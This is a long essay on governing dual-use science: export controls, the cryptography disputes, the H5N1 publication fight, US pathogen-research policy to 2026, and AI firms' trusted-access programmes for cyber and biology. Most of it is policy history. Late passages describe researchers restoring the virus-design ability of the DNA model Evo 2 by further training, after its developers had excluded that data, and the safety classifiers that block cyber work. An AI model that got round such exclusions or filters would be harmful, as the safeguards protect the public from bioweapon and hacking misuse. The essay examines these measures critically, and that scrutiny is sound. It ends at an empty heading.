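Under the Commerce Department's rules, which cover items with both civilian and military uses, an exporter first looks for the item on the department's control list. Each entry gives the reasons for control, such as missile technology or biological weapons, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter must apply for one and wait for a decision. The department keeps extending its controls to intangible things. In November 2026 it issued a rule on foreign data centres that covers some remote access to computing power, according to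 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. A conversation or a close look at a machine can count as a release. Permanent residents are not treated as foreign, so an engineer who got a green card last week may be told things that must be kept from a colleague who has spent ten years at the company on a work visa. When the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

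The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* warned early on of a considerable likelihood that courts would strike down a draft of the Commerce rules as unconstitutional, because it required advance permission for a wide range of protected speech, including conversations. The department's lawyers thought the government could restrict far more conduct if it punished harmful disclosures afterwards.

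The main protection for universities is the exclusion for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A university can lose the exclusion by signing a contract that lets the sponsor veto publication or bars foreign students from the project. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so if a company lends a laboratory its confidential chip design, the students who see it still fall under the rules. Other countries set different limits. In 2012, for example, the Netherlands required an export licence for an influenza paper.

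### The cryptography dispute

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, was mostly government work until the mid-1970s, when university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods. The National Security Agency, which reads foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break and that published work might resemble the methods that protected American messages.

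Replacing those methods would be slow. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA was working on codes and equipment meant to last through 2030, while some machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War. But businesses also needed encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could make the country less secure.

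In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded academic work on cryptography. According to a 1980 U.S. House committee report, they suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. NSF staff had checked this nearly two years earlier and learned that no such directive covered research. The officials said they would have to get a law passed. The NSF agreed to let NSA staff comment on grant proposals but continued to make the funding decisions itself.

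That summer the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that speakers at a planned symposium could be breaking arms export law. Its writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the speakers would have their universities' support.

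The government instead used the patent secrecy law against George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. His university applied for a patent on his encryption device in October 1977, and six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after widespread protests. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, blamed the order on inattention and said that a board of the agency's most senior staff now had to approve requests for secrecy orders.

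In May 1978 the Justice Department concluded that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they required a licence to disclose private researchers' ideas about cryptography. Its opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, left open the possibility of review before publication, with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, which stayed unpublished until a House subcommittee released it in 1980.

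That summer Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the internet's traffic. He said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested the two men talk to the NSA about funding. The NSF funded them anyway. If Adleman got results that might need classifying, his grant required him to withhold them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated its own.

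The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek security clearances, so it had to take on trust that the danger was real. By September 1980, the members from outside government still had not received a copy of the Justice Department's opinion.

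The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess the need for secrecy. It instead recommended the voluntary scheme that later helped the NSA's cryptologists follow the field. Authors would send manuscripts to the agency and a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would be free to ignore the advice of both the agency and the panel.

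Davida was the only member who refused to sign. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls.

In practice the review was light. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, which it settled with the authors. The scheme was still voluntary in 1988, so Davida's main fear had not come true. The agency complained that a paper with a major breakthrough would reach a journal's reviewers as soon as it reached the agency.

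A 1989 case showed how easily a paper could get out. The NSA objected to an encryption paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and the company agreed not to publish it. But a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who put it online. "The N.S.A. has bullied the academic community," Davida told the New York Times, according to MDWiki's *George Davida*.

Wallerstein thought cryptography was an unusually easy field to review. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography every day and could judge a paper for itself.

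The review left export law unchanged. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him both were munitions. It made clear that the paper did not need a licence only after he sued in February 1995.

The U.S. District Court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein in 1996, holding that the licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. It also found the exemption for academic information too vague. The government then moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well. A federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit sided with him in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger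 panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules again before the rehearing.

In 2003, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue (Brausch, 2016). By then the government had said it would not enforce parts of the rules, according to OODA Loop's *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) counts four decisions in Bernstein's favor, but the case left no appeals court precedent for later researchers to use.

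The government relaxed the rules in stages, mostly under pressure from business. In the early 1990s companies could readily export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From the end of 1996 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys, a condition the government dropped two years later. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It broke a 56-bit key in less than three days and could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review, and let anyone post source code online after notifying the government.

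Strong encryption had long since spread abroad. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP was in use outside the United States soon after its release in 1991. The engineer Philip Karn won permission to export a book of encryption programs but not a disk containing the same programs, although any foreign reader could have typed them in from the book. In *Prepared Statement of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, Karn (1997) cited the worldwide availability of encryption in support of a bill to loosen the controls.

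American software companies and their foreign customers suffered most of the harm, and some of it lasted for years. Companies had built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into their products, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into falling back on it. The controls may still have given the NSA more time, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so their messages can remain readable long after strong methods are public.

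The NSA's mathematicians understood cryptography, and licensing officials depended on their advice, but the agency also wanted to keep reading foreign messages. When Britain considered requiring licences to send cryptographic research abroad by email or fax, the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a British think tank, objected that the officials granting the licences would hardly understand the messages. It also thought the proposals might affect the education of three quarters of Cambridge's research students in science and technology.

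### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The same arguments soon spread to other fields. In February 1980 the Commerce Department barred foreign scientists from a California conference on new computer technology. Officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons. The department relented when the State Department intervened, but set conditions on the technical data that speakers could share.

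*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies report partly funded by the Defense Department and the NSF, found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities and open science. The panel, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, was more concerned about the know-how that foreign visitors could pick up by working on a project for a long time.

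The panel wanted university research to remain unrestricted unless it met four conditions. The technology had to be developing fast, have direct military uses or involve production techniques, offer the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon, and be unavailable from countries with weaker controls. Much academic cryptography would probably not have met the last condition, since researchers abroad, such as Adi Shamir in Israel, were also publishing.

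Where research met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the government could keep nationals of certain countries off the project and ask to see manuscripts 60 days in advance. It could request changes but not order them. The panel thought the government should not use export controls on such work.

The National Academies panel had doubts about the tools officials used. The government's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages, and parts of it were secret, so some exporters could not look up what they were supposed to control. The panel recommended a central office of scientific experts to weigh the costs and benefits of openness, and more trained staff for agencies that could show a shortage.

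President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), simplified this scheme by making classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before it awards the money, so that researchers know the terms before they start. If the agency does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

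*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early critique, called that last phrase a loophole. Officials could still invoke the export control laws, because Congress had passed them. In practice, the exclusion for fundamental research exempted most university work from those laws, and later administrations stood by the directive. Restrictions on unclassified research grew after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2008 the Pentagon told its agencies to stop imposing them (Aftergood 2008). A later Pentagon memorandum repeated that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

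In 2026 the directive still protects publication fairly well, but it protects collaboration much less. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that the directive's framework had largely persisted, while newer rules focused on researchers' relationships and behaviour. According to the AAU, a defence act for fiscal 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with listed foreign institutions, and the next year's act extended the limits. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, and some cut ties to comply (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*).

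The NSF followed in July 2026 with a ban, announced in a letter titled *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Senior researchers on its grants may not work with organisations on US restricted lists, hold posts with them or take their money. The NSF plans to apply the ban from fiscal 2027. The Pentagon's funding bans come from Congress, so they fit the directive's exception for statutes. The NSF presents its ban as its own policy, which is harder to reconcile with a directive that protects the conduct of research as well as its publication.

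These newer rules could stop people from acquiring the know-how that worried Corson's panel, which is a reasonable aim, though they do not stop anyone in China from reading the papers. The burden falls on universities and on scientists with foreign partners, as it did in the NIH investigations that began in 2018. Officials can apply the rules without understanding the science, because they look up the partner's name on a list. This makes their decisions predictable, but it also means they treat a joint paper on frogs the same as one on missile guidance.

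### The conviction of John Reece Roth

In September 2008 a jury in Tennessee convicted John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, of violating the arms export rules. Roth was an expert on plasma, or electrically charged gas. A local company had won an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices that would help control the flight of drones, and Roth worked on the project with graduate students, including Xin Dai, who was Chinese, and Sirous Nourgostar, who was Iranian.

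The university's export control officer warned Roth about the project's export restrictions. Technical data from the project reached the foreign students anyway, and in 2006 Roth took project documents on a lecture trip to China. The jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. He received a four-year sentence.

Roth argued that he had not believed the work was covered at that stage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2011, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data were on the State Department's list. The exclusion for fundamental research did not protect him, because he was helping to develop a military product under contractual restrictions.

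It is unclear what the restriction protected. Roth had already published and patented much of the underlying plasma science, and there is no public evidence that China or Iran gained a weapon from the drone data. Prosecutors did not accuse him of spying. Most of the harm fell on Roth, who entered prison in his seventies. Other professors also learned from the case that sharing data with their own students could be a crime.

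Even so, the rules look more defensible here than in the cryptography dispute. They covered a particular military project, so no official had to guess whether a new idea in plasma physics might someday be dangerous, and someone whose job was to know the rules had warned Roth. Four years in prison still seems severe for sharing research data without intending to help a foreign military. The university could also have prevented much of the trouble by keeping foreign students off the project from the start.

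### The control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on common export control lists and write them into their own laws. In December 2013 its members added to the lists tools for "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

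The drafters controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself because controlling it could have made carrying an infected phone across a border illegal.

The control on technology caused most of the trouble. To explain a security flaw, a researcher often has to show how an attacker could use it, which can amount to explaining how to develop intrusion software. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might need a licence to send the company the details. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer might also need a licence to explain the flaw to a foreign colleague at the next desk. Published information was exempt, so it was easier to publish the details, where attackers could also read them, than to report them privately to the company.

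When the Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, where researchers would have shown new flaws in phones so manufacturers could fix them. The department withdrew its proposal, and American negotiators went back to the other members, this time with security researchers advising them.

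In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The United States adopted the amended control in a rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. These exemptions deal with the researchers' main objection, although a company with staff in many countries still has to work out when the exemptions apply.

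The first version burdened the people who fix security flaws, because its drafters understood spyware better than how defenders share information. It also did little to stop the spread of surveillance tools. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, held a broad export licence until Italy revoked it in 2016. Hackers had already published the company's source code in July 2015, so anyone could copy it.

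The company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware under Israeli export licences. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but largely follows its control lists. Investigators later found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists. Better technical training for the licensing officials would probably not have prevented those sales, because their government saw diplomatic value in approving them.

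## How dual-use review in biology has fared

In 2012, the Dutch government told a virologist that he needed an export licence to send a paper to an American journal. By then, a US advisory board had spent about six months reviewing the paper and had changed its mind about it.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had few precedents to follow. Asilomar had dealt with accidents, and few biologists had thought much about deliberate misuse before the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2003 the editors of leading life sciences journals agreed that some results were too dangerous to publish, but admitted that they could not capture them "with lists or definitions". A year later a National Research Council report nevertheless listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved attention, including making a vaccine ineffective and helping a pathogen to spread. According to the National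 Academies, the government created the NSABB in 2005 in response to that report.

The NSABB can advise on a manuscript but cannot stop it. In its first year, the board approved the 1918 influenza paper and suggested changes to the text, but *Science* published it without them.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about 53% of confirmed patients had died, according to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017). The true death rate is probably much lower, because doctors miss mild cases. Two NIH-funded groups wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between people. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

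Both groups made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Fouchier's group altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka's used a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before a gatekeeper had seen the manuscript, so anyone interested already knew that such a virus could be made.

NIH sent the papers to the NSABB that autumn. In December the board unanimously advised *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. One member, David Franz, said he did not want to help amateurs or terrorists do serious harm.

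The editors objected that flu researchers needed those details to protect the public. Bruce Alberts of *Science* later said his journal favoured full publication because there was no mechanism for getting the information to the scientists and health officials who needed it. Redaction could also have disrupted an international agreement made in 2011. Poorer countries share flu virus samples partly because they expect to benefit from the research, and they might have stopped if rich countries had kept the results to themselves.

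In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting recommended publishing both papers in full. The NSABB met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts, a classified briefing, and new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also made clear that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

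The six dissenters thought the revised Fouchier paper could still help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also doubted its value, because the world's disease surveillance was too poor to spot such a virus before it spread. Paul Keim, the board's chair, had earlier expressed the same doubt about surveillance.

One member, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained to NIH in April that its agenda and choice of speakers for the meeting had favoured publication, and that the board had heard from flu researchers with an interest in the outcome but not from disinterested experts. NIH rejected the charge. The majority may still have been right, since the new evidence gave members a reason to change their minds. But NIH had paid for the research and also managed the board, so it should have left the choice of speakers to someone else.

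*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either. Laboratories that track bird flu look for the mutations the papers described, though nobody has shown that this has prevented an outbreak.

### The Dutch export licence

The European Union's export regulation covers dangerous H5 flu viruses and the technology for making them, and it counts emailing that technology to someone outside the EU as an export. In April 2012, when *Science* was ready to publish, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed a permit to send his revised paper abroad. Without one, he risked up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. According to Enemark, no European government had ever required an export permit for a scientific manuscript before.

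Fouchier had said he did not need a permit, but he applied for one after officials discussed the paper with foreign scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague. The minister granted it on 27 April, citing the NSABB's advice among his reasons. The Dutch review was therefore less independent of the American one than it looked. It also came late, because an earlier version of the paper had been sent to the United States the previous autumn.

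Fouchier's employer challenged the requirement in court. The regulation exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, and Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that the paper went beyond known methods, as the interest from *Science* confirmed, and that making an airborne virus was a practical goal. It added that researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

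By that reasoning, almost any new result about how to make a listed virus would need a permit, because journals only want results that add to public knowledge. In June 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam dismissed the case without deciding whether the regulation applied. The court said that Fouchier had applied for a permit and received it, so he had suffered no damage and no longer had a reason to sue. Daniel Bernstein's encryption lawsuit had ended in a similar way. A scientist may therefore be unable to get a ruling without refusing to comply and risking prison.

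Enemark thinks the larger problem was that the regulation gave the government only two choices, to block the paper or let everyone read it. He proposes a third, a "permit for targeted export". The author would list the people who should receive the findings, and the government would license sending them the full details and pay the cost. A journal editor could confirm by letter that reviewers were satisfied with the science, which would give the author some of the credit that publication brings.

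The government would also send the findings and the list of recipients to a United Nations office in Geneva, which would pass them to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. This would make it harder for other countries to accuse the government of hiding weapons research. But it would give the method to well over 150 governments, including any with a secret weapons programme, and each copy could leak.

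The proposal would therefore work better against terrorists than against states. It also lets authors leave their rivals off the list, the kind of abuse that worried Keim in the botulinum case, though an independent panel could check for missing names. Even so, the permit would have given Alberts the mechanism he lacked in 2012. A government unsure about a paper could start with a small group and widen it later, but it could not narrow access once more people had read the paper.

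### What journals found when they screened papers

Few journals have reported what their screening finds. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies that the journal had sought technical assessments of six papers of dual-use concern in 2015 and 2016. It did not reject any of them over the risk. Six papers are too few to conclude much, since a journal that rejected 39% of such papers on average would still pass six in a row about 5% of the time.

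Most journals had done little to screen papers for dual-use risk. Of the 155 journals that replied to a 2011 survey (39% of those asked), only 12 had a written policy on dual-use research, and nine had reviewed any in the previous five years. An earlier survey of 28 major journals found that few of the English-language publishers had a formal biosecurity policy or warned authors about the issue, and that none of the Russian or Chinese ones did. In the 2012 survey, no chief editor reported ever refusing a paper because of dual-use risk, but about three-quarters agreed that editors should consider it.

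The NSABB reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. Some people concluded that dangerous papers are rare, while others concluded that journals fail to notice them. It is unclear who is right, because nobody collects data across journals on papers that editors reject or change for security reasons. Someone could get a rough answer by giving a random sample of published papers to specialists with security clearances and asking how many they would have stopped.

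Screening at this stage also comes too late to keep much secret. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had already sent reporters the 2005 paper on poisoning the milk supply when a health official asked it to delay publication. After a meeting with the government, it published the paper unchanged. Biologists now often post papers online before any editor has read them. Funders can act before there is a result to leak, and the US government has increasingly relied on them to do so.

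### American oversight from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Safety lapses at government laboratories that year had made officials as worried about accidents as about misuse. The table shows how the rules changed afterwards.

| Rules | What they covered | Who judged the risk |
|---|---|---|
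| 2012 and 2014 policies | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins | Funders and institutions |
| 2014 pause | Certain influenza, SARS and MERS experiments | Funders |
| 2017 framework | Work expected to involve enhanced pandemic pathogens | Funders chose the cases and a health department committee reviewed them |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, plus pandemic pathogens | Institutions, funders and their departments |
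| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the work could have one of seven outcomes | Institutions, funders and an independent body |

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for pathogens that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic. NIH and the department's other funders were to identify proposals they reasonably expected to create or use such pathogens. A committee of officials from across the department then reviewed those proposals before any money was paid.

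The committee had examined only three projects by 2021. The first two projects it cleared continued the work of Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the public learned of the approvals from a news report in 2019. The department did not publish the reviewers' names or their reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether it had weighed the risks well.

Critics objected even more to letting a funder decide which of its own projects the committee would see. NIH did not send the committee its grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, reasoning that nobody had shown that the project's bat coronaviruses infected people. In 2021 NIH disclosed that mice infected with one of the altered viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH also said that the project's viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes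 Covid-19 to have started the pandemic.

NIH may have applied the definition correctly, but the same agency had chosen the project, paid for it and decided that it needed no outside review. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework was not clear enough about what funders should "reasonably anticipate".

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It combined the rules on dual-use research with those on pandemic pathogens and covered more agents. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes the compliance instructions NIH gave universities in January 2025. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days.

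Two days later, NIH announced its first steps in its *Implementation Update* (2025). The agency would end support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in place. NIH also told grant holders to review their own projects, according to a University of Maine notice.

Funders paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a rule inspired by fears of a pandemic. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. The order set a deadline of early September 2025 for the replacement policy, which did not appear until July 2026.

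The 2026 policy refuses federal money for research that could do serious harm to society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
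- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Fouchier's experiment would almost certainly fail the test today. A study of how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a new drug is harder to classify, because it could produce one of the seven outcomes and reviewers must then judge whether it could do serious harm, for instance by overwhelming hospitals. The policy requires them to weigh the benefits for new treatments but doesn't specify how much those benefits should count.

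Projects that might produce such an outcome can still be funded if the new independent body finds that they fall outside the ban. The body addresses part of the criticism of the 2017 framework. The U.S. Government says it must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report on its recommendations every year. Funders must send it researchers' statements about proposals under consideration, even when the researchers report no danger. But the funding agencies set up the body and still make the final decision.

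The policy leaves publication decisions mostly to journals, which "could consider" stricter review for risky manuscripts. It exempts purely computational work, such as designing a new microbe with software, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. It encourages, but does not require, companies that receive no federal money to follow it.

As of December 2026, the new policy is in force and the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 rules no longer apply. The independent body was due by 18 October and guidance for universities by 17 November. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, flagged projects stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

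A separate rule controls materials. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, reports that by July 2027 scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Like the FBI's checks on people who handle listed pathogens, this rule makes it harder to act on dangerous knowledge without restricting the knowledge itself.

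Scientists disagree about whether the 2026 policy is too strict. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy will discourage all research on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of such experiments, says the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it.

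### Whether rules can describe dangerous knowledge

Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how governments handle security risks in science, thinks rules like these start from a wrong idea of knowledge. (He is not the Evans who wrote with Selgelid and Simpson.) In *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, a 2016 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that officials treat knowledge as separate pieces that they can release or hold back. But a published method is of little use to a reader without the training to carry it out, and scientists get much of that training by working beside someone who already can. So a paper's danger depends on who has the skills, equipment and intention to use it.

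In 2002 scientists reported that they had built live polio virus from DNA ordered by mail. The experiment helped persuade people that biology needed dual-use rules, but the American list that followed did not include polio. A second essay, Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022), describes a drug company whose researchers had never considered that their software might be misused. When they tried misusing it for a conference, the software generated 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six hours.

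Evans uses the H5N1 papers to argue for more communication. He says the NSABB's concerns eased once the researchers explained the background to their work, its safety measures and its benefits. His account explains only part of what happened, because a third of the board still thought Fouchier's revised paper was dangerous. Evans also quotes Kathleen Vogel of North Carolina State University, who thought that one trained intelligence analyst could have learned far more from ten days of laboratory visits than from reading the manuscripts.

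He would teach students about security from the start and reward scientists for finding weaknesses, as computer security firms do. He would also build lasting contacts between laboratories and agencies such as the FBI, so that a worried scientist knows whom to call. Those contacts could reveal a new kind of danger before anyone has written a rule about it.

A committee reviewing a proposal has to approve or refuse it, so it needs a definite rule to apply. If committees are told only to consider the context, two of them can reach opposite answers and both defend them, and a scientist whose project is refused has no rule to appeal to. Michael Imperiale and David Relman of Stanford accept that where to draw the line depends on context, including whether a treatment exists and the state of world politics. They still told the National Academies committee that nobody should try to make HIV spread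 through the air.

The reaction to the 2026 policy supports this reply. The policy moved from listing agents towards judging consequences, which is partly what Evans wanted. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would make the rules harder to understand. Better drafting might help, but some of the difficulty would remain, since the experts who rated the student projects disagreed widely even with detailed questions to guide them.

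Evans concedes that lists have a "very limited, though still essential" use. A regime can use a short published list to pick out cases and then examine each one in its setting. Spending ten days at each of the 40 paused projects would take 400 days, or about a year for two analysts. No agency could do that for every biology grant, so it needs a list to decide where to send its analysts. It could also send them to a few randomly chosen unlisted projects to learn what the list is missing.

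### Grading pathogen data

In February 2026 a group that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University proposed in *Science* that data about pathogens be graded by what someone could do with them, and that only the most dangerous data be restricted. Their "biosecurity data levels" run from 0 to 4 and are modeled on biosafety levels, which set how carefully laboratories must contain a microbe.

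Nearly all biological data would be at level 0 and stay open to everyone. The higher levels would cover data that could teach an AI model how changes to a virus affect traits such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Only approved researchers could use data at the highest level, and they would work inside secure computer systems.

The proposal responds to a weakness in AI developers' existing precautions. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data, partly so that the model could not help design them. Other researchers later restored some of that ability by training the model further on public virus sequences. If the data are public, excluding them protects only until someone else adds them back. Grading would therefore be much more effective at controlling future data than sequences already online.

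Biologists already have experience with this kind of access through NIH, which has for years kept some human genetic data in a controlled archive. Researchers apply to use the data for a stated purpose, and a committee decides whether to let them. The archive is meant to protect patients' privacy, and a leak from it would do less harm than the release of instructions for causing a pandemic. But it shows that Campbell's questions about who holds the data and who may see them can be answered.

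Such an archive would have helped only partly in 2012. *Science* could have printed Fouchier's argument and put his measurements in the archive, where flu researchers could check them. But the most sensitive part of his result was a handful of mutations, which a reader of the archive could easily write down. Grading works better for the huge datasets that AI models need, because a few remembered lines are of little use for training a model.

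Someone would still have to assign the grades, and the researchers who made a dataset may grade it too low so that it stays open, or too high so that rivals can't get it. The grades also need to change over time, because the danger of a dataset may fall once there is a good vaccine or rise as AI models improve.

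## AI companies' vetting of users for restricted cyber and biology capabilities

Researchers can keep dangerous data out of an AI model's training, but a company with a capable model must also decide whose requests the model will answer. The wording of a request is rarely enough to decide this. "Find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from someone planning to exploit them.

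An AI company that answers both attackers and defenders helps the attackers, but if it refuses both, defenders lose a tool that attackers may find elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the companies block for everyone else. Automated filters called classifiers do much of the blocking. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models stop most cyber work.

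The companies block some biology for the same reason. Anthropic used to aim its biology filters mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company tightened them for recent models because it could no longer rule out that the models would help experts do dangerous research.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started this programme in April 2026 with one level of access and replaced that level with three in October. The table follows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

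| Tier | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
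| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every tier includes Anthropic's Mythos models, which are its most capable at hacking. All tiers rule out extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and none loosens the filters on biology. Anthropic keeps participants' data to check for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

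For the top tier, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, which issued an order on frontier models in June. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and must explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access.

Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. This is much faster than contesting the refusal of a security clearance, but the new application goes back to Anthropic, and the published terms mention no outside appeal. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

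### A testing firm and an independent researcher

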